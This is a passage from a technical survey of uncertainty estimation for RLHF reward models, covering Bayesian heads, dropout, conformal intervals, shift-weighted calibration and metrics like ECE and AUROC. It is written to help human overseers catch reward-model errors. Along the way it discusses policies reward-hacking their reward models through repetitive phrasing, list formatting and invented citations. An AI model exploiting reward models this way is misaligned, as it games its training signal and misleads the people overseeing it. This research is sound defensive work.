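| Gaussian-process layer | Weights on random features of the embedding | One pass over the data | One pass and a matrix product |

Laplace over adapters uses the same formula but replaces z with g, the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights, so that u = √(gᵀH⁻¹g). For a linear head, the gradient with respect to the head's weights is z itself. Because adapters sit inside the backbone, this estimate includes some uncertainty about the features as well as about how to weigh them. There are so many adapter weights that the exact H is too large, so developers approximate it in blocks.

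Monte Carlo dropout starts from a common training technique, dropout, which sets a random share of features to zero at each step. The developer leaves dropout on after training, scores the same response many times and takes the standard deviation. For a linear head with dropout rate q, the result has an exact formula:

u = √(q/(1 − q) · Σ(θᵢzᵢ)²).

With q = 0.1, u is 0.67 for A and 0.83 for B. B's estimate is larger only because its score is larger. The formula does not include the number of labels, so the 20-fold difference in data between the two directions affects u only through the weights. Dropout deeper in the network is more complicated, but this simple case is a reason not to assume that its spread measures a lack of data.

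A Gaussian-process layer fixes a different problem. The linear head's u depends on direction and length, so a response at (0.1, 0.1) gets a u of only 0.05 even if no training response was anywhere near it. Xu and colleagues pass the embedding h of a prompt with both responses through D random features,

φ(h) = √(2s²/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where W and b hold random numbers that never change and s² sets the scale. The product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is close to s² when two embeddings are near each other and close to zero when they are far apart. After training, one more pass over the data builds H as before, with φ in place of d. The uncertainty is

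u = √(1 + c · φᵀH⁻¹φ),

where c is a scaling factor. Far from all the training data, u approaches a ceiling of √(1 + cs²/λ). Xu and colleagues also divide the predicted score difference by u, which pulls the preference probability toward 0.5 on unfamiliar pairs. Sending the pairs with the highest u to a stronger judge raised accuracy more than sending random ones.

This works only if distances between embeddings reflect distances between inputs. Spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input, is meant to preserve the distances between inputs. A transformer block adds a correction f(x) to its input x. If f stretches distances by a factor of at most a, with a below 1, two different inputs stay at least 1 − a times their original distance apart, so the block can't map them to the same point. Xu and colleagues normalize only the linear output layer of each block,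 so their network isn't guaranteed to meet this condition. Even a network that met it would keep "the dose is safe" close to "the dose is unsafe" if the two inputs started close together.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026) measures the memory and computation that several such methods need on question-answering models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Laplace over adapters needed by far the most memory, and the gap widened with model size. Dropout in the adapters needed ten full passes per answer. The Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when training data were scarce, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew.

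Temperature scaling, which divides a model's outputs by one number chosen on validation data, was often competitive. It can correct general overconfidence, but it doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so it can't show an overseer which confident scores come from unfamiliar inputs. None of these tests involved reward models.

### Experiments with Bayesian reward models

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a Laplace approximation over adapter weights reduces overoptimization. The tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Raising n strengthens the optimization without training the policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter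 policy, and a 70-million-parameter reward model learned from those labels. The policy then generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting the best of 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 from the original policy.

With the plain score, true reward eventually fell as n grew. Yang and colleagues also ranked responses by r − k·u or r − k·u², with k between 1 and 30, and both penalties improved the true reward of the responses picked. Large values of k did more harm with the standard deviation penalty (k·u) than with the variance penalty (k·u²). An ensemble of ordinary reward models also clearly beat the single model, and applying Laplace to each member improved it further. The paper plots these gains but doesn't tabulate them. Yang and colleagues tried several values of k, but Hahami and colleagues later derived k = 1/(2β) for the variance penalty, where β is the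 KL coefficient.

There is less evidence that the method helps in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues show a response that repeats phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality" until it ends. The small reward model scored it 7.1 and the large one −0.9. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't test the method, because the response came from a policy trained against the plain score and the paper doesn't give the response's uncertainty. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method also helps in RLHF, but they present no results for this.

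Cercola and colleagues used a Bayesian head to choose which pairs to label. They again used a 70-million-parameter model, and another reward model labeled the pairs in place of human raters. They chose one response in each pair by sampling from the posterior, and the other for high uncertainty, a high score, or a mix of the two. After 1,400 labels, accuracy on new pairs was 0.596 when choosing by uncertainty, 0.593 by score, and 0.597 by the mix, compared with 0.561 for random pairs. After 3,500 labels, in a single run, accuracy was 0.587 when choosing by uncertainty and 0.635 by score, compared with 0.549 for random pairs.

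This is a better result than Gleave and Irving got with ensemble disagreement, but it isn't clear that the uncertainty estimate is the reason, since choosing the rival by score did as well or better. The head's H also covered only about 512 of the roughly 6 million weights that training changed.

### Reward models that update from a few examples

With an ordinary Bayesian head, new labels change the scores only after the developer refits the head. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model to read example preferences as part of its input, so its judgments change without retraining. For each pair, the model returns a Beta distribution over the preference probability, with mean μ, concentration τ and standard deviation √(μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1)). At a mean of 0.62, raising τ from 2 to 20 reduces the standard deviation from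 0.28 to 0.11.

Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, close to the 70.2% of a conventional reward model given no examples. Hong and colleagues also reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the same share of the model's decisions reversed. The average gap between the two shares was 0.099 with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. This test, which they call calibration, checks whether the mean follows the examples but not whether τ is low where the model is wrong.

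There is a theoretical reason to doubt that τ does this. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a given number of examples, one value of τ minimizes the loss on any pair. With their main model's settings, that value is 2 + 10N for N examples, which is 12 with one example and 162 with 16. It depends on the number of examples, not on whether they are relevant to the pair. A trained network may not reach this optimum, so τ could still carry some information about individual pairs.

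The same flexibility gives whoever picks the examples considerable control. When the examples favoured harmful or dishonest responses, the model followed them in up to 89% of cases.

### How the prior and the curvature set the scale

Only the prior limits u in directions that the training data never covered, so a response one unit along such a direction has u = 1/√λ. *RewardUQ* chose λ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, for which this u is 31.6, 10 and 3.2. It made the choice using validation pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, and these are poor evidence about directions that the dataset doesn't cover.

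Its printed equations also give λ two different strengths, because the training loss averages over the pairs while H sums over them. With about 62,000 pairs, λ in H would have to be 62,000 times as large to match the strength of the prior in training, which would make u about 250 times smaller in uncovered directions.

The curvature can be wrong too. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors p(1 − p), following earlier work that did so to reduce the compute needed to update H as labels arrive. Every pair then counts at least four times as much as it should, and the factor is larger for pairs with a clear winner. In the two-entry example, H becomes diag(944, 44), and u falls from 0.1 to 0.03 for A and from 0.5 to 0.15 for B. The probability that A deserves the higher score drops from 16% to less than 0.1%, with the same data and weights.

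For these reasons, an overseer shouldn't read u as a standard deviation until someone has checked it against labelled cases. *RewardUQ* multiplies u by 0.5 to form intervals for the Bayesian head, but by 2 for dropout and for ensembles of small heads. The ranking of responses by u is more robust than the size of u, since multiplying H by a constant doesn't change the ranking. Leaving out p(1 − p) can still change the ranking when some directions have more one-sided pairs than others.

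### When the embedding misses what is new

No choice of λ or H can make up for an embedding that leaves out what is unusual about a response. Suppose a response supports its claims with invented citations, which no training response did. If the backbone places it at (1, 0.02), its u is 0.10, the same as A's, and the overseer gets no warning. If the embedding had another entry for invented citations, the training data would never have covered it. A response with a 1 there would then have a u of about 1.0 under the same head and formula, and the overseer would be warned.

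*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers the smallest change in the weights that would move a response's score to the other side of the average for its prompt. It proves that, to a first approximation, this change is never larger when the backbone's weights can change too than when only the head's can. Looking at the head alone can therefore overstate how secure a score is.

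Head-only estimates were still somewhat informative in the paper's experiments. Responses that looked more secure by the head alone also held up better when the researchers perturbed all the weights. The paper's toy model is weaker support because it assumes the embedding registers new features. Two of its eight possible outputs exploit the reward model, and they use features that the other six lack, so a measure based on the embedding finds them easily.

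Like an ensemble of small heads, a Bayesian head therefore depends heavily on its backbone. The reward-trained backbones in *RewardUQ* had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs. H is computed only from the pairs used to fit the head, so u does not include uncertainty about what the backbone learned from those earlier pairs.

Reward training may also cause the backbone to lose useful features. It favors features that predict preferences and does nothing to preserve those that never mattered in the training data. When a policy finds a new exploit, its responses may differ from familiar ones in exactly those features. *RewardUQ* reports gains for reward-trained backbones on a public benchmark, which is only weak evidence about responses that a policy discovers during training.

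A developer can test for this blind spot by taking familiar responses, adding one feature that the training data lack, and comparing u before and after. If u hardly changes, a low u on the policy's responses is not evidence that the reward model has learned to score that feature.

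## Setting intervals and answer sets with conformal methods

The scale of an ensemble's spread or a Bayesian head's u depends on the developer's choices, so someone has to check it against labelled cases before relying on it. Conformal methods start from labelled cases, measuring how far the reward model's scores were from people's ratings. They then make new intervals wide enough to have contained a chosen share of those ratings.

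### A cutoff from past errors

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a finished reward model and a calibration set, meaning rated responses that played no part in training. It has four steps:

1. Choose α, the share of ratings that the intervals may miss, such as 10%.
2. For each of the n calibration responses, calculate the error |rating − score|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the cutoff q.
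4. For a new response, report the interval from score − q to score + q.

With 99 calibration responses and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.4, response A, with a score of 2.0, gets the interval 0.6 to 3.4, and response B, with a score of 2.5, gets 1.1 to 3.9.

The proof that this works uses only the ranks of the errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines cases as exchangeable when every order of them is equally likely. If the 99 calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, the new response's unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. The interval contains the new rating exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which happens exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability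 is therefore 90/100. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows more generally that a cutoff at the b-th smallest of n calibration errors has coverage b/(n + 1). Ties between errors can only raise the coverage.

The argument holds even if the reward model is inaccurate. A poor model makes large errors, which raise the cutoff and widen the intervals. But the calibration responses must be separate from the training data. A model usually makes smaller errors on responses it was trained on, so the error on a new response would tend to rank near the top of the calibration errors.

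The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of coverage for individual sets. With 99 cases, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points. They recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually give coverage between 88% and 92%. A 10% miss rate requires at least nine cases, because with fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of errors in the list.

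The ratings must be on the same scale as the scores. A reward model trained only on pairwise comparisons has no fixed zero point, so the developer must first centre its scores for each prompt and convert them to the rating scale, using data outside the calibration set.

### Dividing errors by the ensemble's spread

A and B got equally wide intervals, although the five ensemble members nearly agree about A and split over B. To use that information, the developer divides each calibration error by the ensemble's standard deviation on the same response before sorting. If the cutoff for these scaled errors is 1.8, the intervals are

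A: 2.0 ± 1.8 × 0.158 = 2.0 ± 0.28,
B: 2.5 ± 1.8 × 1.513 = 2.5 ± 2.72.

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) describes intervals whose width varies in this way. The rank argument still applies because it works for any measure of error the developer chooses before looking at the calibration set.

A conformal method can therefore calibrate an ensemble or a Bayesian head rather than replace it. If a different prior doubled every u, the scaled errors and the cutoff would halve and the intervals would stay the same. This corrects the scale of the uncertainty estimates but not a bad ranking. When two members add 3 to their scores for a prompt, the spreads of A and B swap, and the wide and narrow intervals swap with them. If such shifts are as common in the calibration set as in new data, average coverage is still 90%, but the widths are meaningless.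 Angelopoulos and Bates similarly note that random noise produces valid but useless sets.

The spread of an ensemble reflects epistemic uncertainty, but ratings also vary because raters disagree. Where the ensemble's members agree almost perfectly, ordinary rater noise is many times their spread, and these cases raise the cutoff for every response. The developer can include an estimate of the noise in the divisor. If ratings of the same response have a standard deviation of 0.5, the combined divisors for A and B are 0.52 and 1.59, so B's interval is three times as wide as A's instead of ten times.

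### Answer sets for pairs of responses

Most preference data record choices rather than ratings, so the conformal method returns a set of possible answers instead of an interval. For each calibration pair, the error is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. If the cutoff is 0.7, the set for a new pair contains every response that the model gives at least a 0.3 probability of being preferred.

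The ensemble's average probability for B was 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for A. Both exceed the 0.3 threshold, so the set contains both responses, and an overseer can read it as "cannot tell". If the average for B were 0.90, A would have 0.10 and the set would contain only B. The set doesn't show whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric.

A very accurate reward model can produce empty sets. If the cutoff were 0.3, a response would need a probability of at least 0.7, and neither response in the 0.60 case would qualify. An overseer should treat an empty set as another "cannot tell".

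The coverage guarantee for answer sets is easy to misread because a set with both responses can never miss. All the permitted misses may therefore fall on the pairs where the model returns a single response. Suppose it returns both responses for 60 of 100 pairs and a single response for the other 40. With 10 misses, coverage is 90%, but a quarter of the single responses are wrong. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts misses this way for AI judges, treating a set with both responses as an abstention. *SCOPE* (2026), also about AI judges, instead bounds the error rate among the judgments the system accepts, which is closer to what an overseer needs when deciding about deferral.

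Valid sets can also be too large to be useful. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) put conformal sets around AI judges' ratings of summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. For one judge's ratings of coherence, the sets had 94.7% coverage against a target of 90%, but contained an average of 3.04 of the five possible ratings. Lowering the target to 80% reduced that average only to 2.98, probably because whole-number ratings leave few distinct cutoffs.

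A set's coverage guarantee depends on the labels used for calibration. If each label is one rater's choice, 90% coverage applies to the choice of another rater drawn the same way. If the labels are majority votes, it applies to the majority vote. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, warn that the standard method assumes one true label per case, an assumption that fails where people legitimately disagree. They use a variant that calibrates on several labels for the same case. Its guarantee applies to the distribution of labels but is weaker, falling from 1 − α to 1 − 2α (from 90% to 80%, for example), though coverage in practice is often near the original target. They urge researchers to collect several labels per case.

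### Coverage on average and coverage for each response

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. An overseer looking at one response would prefer conditional coverage, where the intervals for responses just like it also contain the rating 90% of the time.

The difference matters for a shared error such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Suppose that 8% of responses are lists, as in their preference data, and that a reward model overrates every list by more than the cutoff. The intervals could then miss the rating of every list and still have 90% coverage if they contained the ratings of about 98% of the other responses. Calibration would count these misses, whereas disagreement between ensemble members would not reveal the shared error. But the misses would fall within the permitted 10%, so the coverage figure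 would not show that the intervals fail on every list.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every response without assumptions about the data. The calibration set almost never contains an exact match for a new response, so it provides no direct evidence about identical responses. A developer can get coverage for groups by calculating a separate cutoff for each one, which would give lists their own, larger cutoff. But the developer has to choose the groups in advance and have enough calibration examples of each, so an exploit that the policy discovers later won't have its own cutoff.

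### UARM, a reward model that predicts quantiles

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, aim for conditional coverage with UARM, a reward model that learns the shape of the rating distribution. UARM returns K + 1 quantiles for each response instead of one score. For instance, 90% of ratings for such a response should fall at or below the 90% quantile.

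UARM learns the quantiles with the pinball loss, which weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is τd if the estimate is d below the actual rating and (1 − τ)d if it is d above. At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for an estimate one point too low and 0.1 for an estimate one point too high. Raising the estimate therefore lowers the average loss as long as more than 10% of ratings lie above it, so the average loss is smallest at the 90% quantile.

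The median serves as the reward. Neighbouring quantiles divide the scale into K bands, each of which should contain an equal share of the ratings. Suppose K is 5 and the quantiles for one response are 1.0, 2.5, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4 and 4.0. The shortest runs of neighbouring bands are

| Bands in the run | Shortest run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 to 4.0 |
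| 5 | 1.0 to 4.0 |

A calibration response's conformal error is the number of bands in the smallest such run that contains its actual rating. Here the error would be one for a rating of 3 and four for a rating of 4. The developer sorts these errors and picks the cutoff as before. If the cutoff is four bands, this response's interval is 2.5 to 4.0. The same cutoff gives a wider interval to a response with more widely spaced quantiles.

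Pan and colleagues prove marginal coverage by the rank argument and name exchangeability as the only condition. The proof also assumes that each run of bands lies inside the next longer one, which isn't always true. When raters disagree about a response, the shortest run of two bands may lie among the low ratings and the shortest run of three among the high ones. With a cutoff of three, the interval would then leave out low ratings that needed only two bands. Extending each run to form the next would ensure the nesting that the proof requires.

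Their theorem on conditional coverage needs stronger assumptions. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, the ratings for each response must have a single peak, and the learned quantiles must approach the true ones as data accumulate. Coverage then approaches 90% for nearly all responses as the calibration set grows. The result depends mostly on the assumption about the quantiles, which takes for granted much of what an overseer doubts, namely that the model has learned how people rate each kind of response.

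The width of a UARM interval mostly reflects how much ratings vary among similar training responses. Pan and colleagues expect the interval to widen on responses that are hard for the model to score, but the pinball loss does not force it to widen on responses unlike the training data.

The intervals cover a dataset's ratings, which may differ from what people value. Pan and colleagues used helpfulness ratings from HelpSteer, overall scores from UltraFeedback and levels of harm severity from PKU-SafeRLHF, and held out a fifth of each training set for calibration. An AI model produced the UltraFeedback scores, so a perfect interval there would show an overseer the range of scores that model would probably give. Ratings have one advantage over pairwise comparisons, because they fix the zero point. On all three datasets, UARM's scores were the most accurate of the methods compared when each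 method kept only the half of the responses it was most certain about.

### Calibrating scores for reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. Developers often interpret its score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the correct answer. Unlike most rewards, this probability has a true value that can be measured. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) estimated it by having the language model complete each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers.

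The scores of a leading process reward model were much too optimistic, especially for weak language models and hard problems. For one 7-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed success, was 0.51. Temperature scaling and similar corrections did poorly on these harder problems because they adjust all scores by the same rule. Park and colleagues instead replaced the output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. After they trained it on partial solutions to 500 easier problems, the error fell to 0.07.

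A constant prediction could match some of these reductions in calibration error. For a model that solved only 0.4% of the AIME problems, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.004, but always predicting near-certain failure would have done about as well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that always predicting the average success rate gives zero calibration error. In that study, 100 labels were enough to reduce an AI judge's calibration error on individual steps from 0.073 to 0.011. A single calibration worked across several domains but failed for code, where a judge that only reads a program can miss faults that appear when the program runs.

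The low quantile is useful because overestimating the success rate leads to too few attempts. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a language model needs 7 attempts if each succeeds half the time, but 44 if each succeeds one time in ten. Park and colleagues used the predicted 10% quantile to choose the number of attempts, up to 64. On the MATH500 problem set, the weakest model had an accuracy of 47.6% with all 64 attempts. With the uncorrected scores, it made about one attempt per problem and its accuracy was 22.8%. With the corrected scores, it used 64% of the full attempt budget and reached 46.2%. Park and colleagues also show how a conformal adjustment on held-out problems turns the quantile into a lower bound with a guarantee. That guarantee, too, is for problems like those in the held-out set, and the success rates apply only to the language model that produced them.

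### Weighting preference data

Conformal scores can also be used before the reward model exists. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each training pair by the reliability of its two answers. The method measures how typical an answer is of the language model that generated it, using the answer's probability or how often similar answers recur, and builds conformal sets at 80% and 50% coverage. The sets each answer belongs to determine the pair's weight, which multiplies the pair's training loss.

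The weighting improved average quality, as judged by GPT-4o, by 0.3 to 1.6 points out of 100 across 18 combinations of model, dataset and training method. These gains are hard to attribute to conformal prediction. Chen and colleagues treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable, but an 80% set is the 50% set plus less typical answers. A typical answer can also be wrong, and the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the weights or to the reward model trained with them.

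### What policy training does to the guarantee

All these guarantees hold only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration set, and they become steadily less so during reinforcement learning. Suppose again that the intervals miss every list and contain 98% of the other ratings. Once about half of the policy's responses are lists, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, coverage falls from 90% to 49%, even though the reward model, the cutoff and the raters have not changed. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift of this kind may make UARM's intervals unreliable.

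Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration responses that the new policy is more likely to write. Let w(x) be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Calibration response i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new response, whose own weight is w(x) over the same total. The cutoff is the smallest error at which the weights of all calibration responses with errors up to that size add up to 90%. If they never do, the interval is infinite.

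The method assumes that people would rate a given response the same way before and after the shift, which is reasonable if the raters and instructions stay the same. It also requires the ratio w. In many applications someone has to estimate w, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), on predicting long-run returns in reinforcement learning, shows that coverage then depends on how accurate the estimate is. For reward models, a developer with both policies can instead calculate w from the probability that each policy gives to a response.

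Overlap is a bigger problem for them, because the old policy must have written enough responses of the kind that the new one favours. Picking the best of 16 responses is a mild form of optimization, and a response that outscores a share v of the old policy's responses to the same prompt has a ratio of exactly w = 16v¹⁵. Nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring responses, so the effective number of calibration cases, 1/Σpᵢ², falls from 1,000 to about 121. With only 99 cases, a top-scoring response itself has about 14% of the weight, so the calibration weights can't add up to 90% and its interval is infinite. For the best of 12,500, the selection that Yang and colleagues studied, a single calibration case would usually have almost all the weight.

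Angelopoulos and Bates also describe a bound that doesn't need the ratio. With equal weights, coverage is at least about 1 − α − 2ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If α is 0.1 and the distance is 0.05, coverage is still at least about 80%. For best-of-16 sampling, the distance is 0.78 and the bound is below zero, so it gives no guarantee.

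Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that weighted methods cover the responses of a fixed policy. If a developer uses the intervals to choose the policy during training, the choice depends on the calibration labels and favours policies whose risk those labels happen to understate, even when the weights are perfect. They propose capping the ratio w. The method starts from a safe policy, tries progressively looser caps, and stops before the estimated risk exceeds a limit set by the user. Rejection sampling, which discards some of the new policy's responses, then enforces the cap. This bounds the average rate of a labelled harm, such as false claims, instead of coverage. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on active learning and the design of biological molecules, but not on RLHF.

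Adaptive methods use new labels instead of the ratio. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed one such rule in 2021. With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate for the next interval by 0.9γ, and each success raises it by 0.1γ. These adjustments balance only when one interval in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the policy keeps changing. The miss rate can still be far from 10% over shorter stretches. Each update also needs a new label, and a training run generates far more responses than people can rate, so the rule could use only a sample of them. Pan and colleagues leave adaptive calibration of UARM to later research.

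For a development team that can pay for some labels, the simplest option is to pause training, have people rate at least 99 random responses from the current policy, and calculate a new cutoff. The original guarantee then holds for further responses from that version of the policy to similar prompts, until training resumes. If the team calibrates ten versions and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals, it needs another set of ratings to measure that version's coverage.

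## Checking and comparing the estimates before anyone relies on them

Conformal intervals can reach their guaranteed coverage even when their widths are meaningless, and ensembles and Bayesian heads come with no coverage guarantee. A developer should therefore test any of these estimates on human-labelled pairs held out from training, and should use more than one test, because an estimate can score perfectly on one and fail another.

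### Accuracy, calibration and bounds

The first measure to check is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that the rater preferred. It determines how many errors an uncertainty estimate could flag. Noisy labels limit how high this accuracy can be. With the label noise that Aouad and colleagues measured, even a perfect reward model would have been only 66.4% accurate.

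Label noise also makes epistemic estimates look worse than they are. An ensemble with plenty of data should have a small spread on a pair that raters consistently disagree on, yet its prediction will often differ from a single rater's choice. Collecting several labels per pair and testing against the majority reduces this problem.

The next check is calibration. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predicted probabilities into bins and compares each bin's average with what raters did:

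ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − observed frequency|.

If a fifth of the predictions fall in a bin where the average predicted probability is 0.80, and raters preferred those responses 70% of the time, the bin adds 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the expected calibration error.

Preference datasets often list the preferred response first, which would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* therefore enters each pair in both orders. A model that gives 0.5 to every pair then has an ECE of zero, even though it doesn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows more generally that under all previously known calibration measures, predicting the overall average for every case scores at least as well as giving the true probabilities.

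If the estimate comes with bounds, those need checking too. *RewardUQ* groups pairs by the lower bound on the preference probability and counts an error only where raters preferred the response less often than that bound. Its method gave B a range of 0.24 to 0.90 against A. For a group of pairs with a lower bound of 0.24, the error would be 0.04 if raters preferred the response in 20% of them, and zero if they preferred it in 60%. Upper bounds need no separate check, because reversing the order of a pair turns one bound into the other. But a range of 0 to 1 never produces an error, so a small error means little unless the ranges are also reasonably narrow.

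### Calibrated, yet useless for finding errors

Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs and gets 75 right. The table compares three sets of confidence values for the same 100 judgments. An overseer can recheck only 40 of them and starts with the least confident.

| Estimate | Confidence in the judgment | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found in 40 rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 75% on every pair | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 10 of 25, on average |
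| Sorted | 90% on 60 pairs (54 right), 52.5% on 40 pairs (21 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.154 | 19 of 25 |
| Inflated | 99% on the same 60 pairs, 80% on the same 40 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.189 | 19 of 25 |

The flat estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show the overseer which pairs to recheck first. The inflated estimate is badly overconfident, but it still helps the overseer find 19 of the 25 errors.

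AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ability to separate right judgments from wrong ones. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) defines it as the share of all pairings of a right judgment with a wrong one in which the right one has the higher confidence. Ties count half, so an estimate that gives every judgment the same confidence gets 0.5. The sorted estimate has 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairings. The right judgment has the higher confidence in 1,026 of them and ties in 723, which gives an AUROC of 0.74.

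The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right judgment counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It depends on both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. The flat estimate scores slightly better than the inflated one, even though the inflated one is more useful to an overseer looking for errors.

Poor calibration is also much easier to repair. A developer with some labelled pairs can map 99% to 90% and 80% to 52.5%, but no rescaling can make a constant confidence value informative. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged as long as it preserves the order of the confidence values. After Park and colleagues recalibrated three process reward models, one that had been poorly calibrated was better calibrated than the other two.

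Confidence estimates with similar calibration can differ greatly in resolution, which is how much actual accuracy varies between high and low confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways to read a language model's confidence in its answers. Their ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but confidence based on agreement among repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of confidence the model stated in words. The three signals covered partly different questions, so the comparison isn't exact.

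*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured discrimination directly in an ensemble of five preference models, which judge pairs of responses instead of scoring each one separately. The labels came from a synthetic oracle rather than people. Accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the tenth of pairs with the lowest variance to 59.4% in the tenth with the highest, and the AUROC was 0.670. Disagreement was clearly informative, but about 8% of the judgments on which the members agreed most were wrong.

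Using a confidence signal with an AUROC around 0.7 to filter out errors also removes many correct judgments. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated confidence signal for a language model's answers, with an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also removed 52% of the correct ones. If a reward model's 100 judgments followed the same pattern, the overseer would have to send about 62 of them for a second opinion.

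### Errors among the most confident judgments

Overseers will mostly leave confident judgments unchecked, so errors in those judgments do the most harm. *RewardUQ* calls a judgment confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. With intervals of one standard deviation each way, A's interval runs from 1.84 to 2.16 and B's from 0.99 to 4.01. A's lies entirely inside B's, so the preference for B is unconfident.

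This test is cautious because the sum of two responses' spreads can never be smaller than the spread of their difference. Here, the judgment would count as confident only if B led by more than 0.16 + 1.51 = 1.67, whereas the standard deviation of the difference is 1.42. Like any spread around a single score, the intervals are meaningful only if the scores are centred.

Grouping judgments by confidence and correctness gives four rates, each a share of all test pairs. If the sorted estimate's 60 high-confidence judgments count as confident, 54% of all judgments are confident and right, and 6% are confident and wrong. The error rate among the confident judgments is therefore 10%, which is more useful than the 6% figure to an overseer who plans to accept those judgments.

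To rank methods, *RewardUQ* combines the rates into one score. With a for accuracy, CR for the confident-right rate and CW for the confident-wrong rate, it is

score = CR / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CW / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

The sorted estimate scores 0.54/0.80 − 0.06/0.40 = 0.53. If the intervals had zero width, every judgment would count as confident and the score would be 0.31. At 75% accuracy, one confident error cancels two confident correct judgments, and at 90% accuracy it cancels about 3.3. That weighting may suit a developer choosing which pairs to label next. An overseer for whom an unnoticed error does far more harm should look at the confident-wrong rate itself.

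A low error rate among confident judgments takes many labels to measure. If raters check 100 randomly chosen confident judgments and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, applied these checks to four kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model:

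- 20 small neural-network heads on a frozen backbone
- eight low-rank adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head
- dropout with 20 random masks
- a Bayesian linear head

The dropout method used a language model fine-tuned directly on preference pairs. The model's reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before.

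The base models were Qwen 3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models further trained to predict preferences. The adapters and dropout need more compute, so these two methods were tested only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and a set built for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

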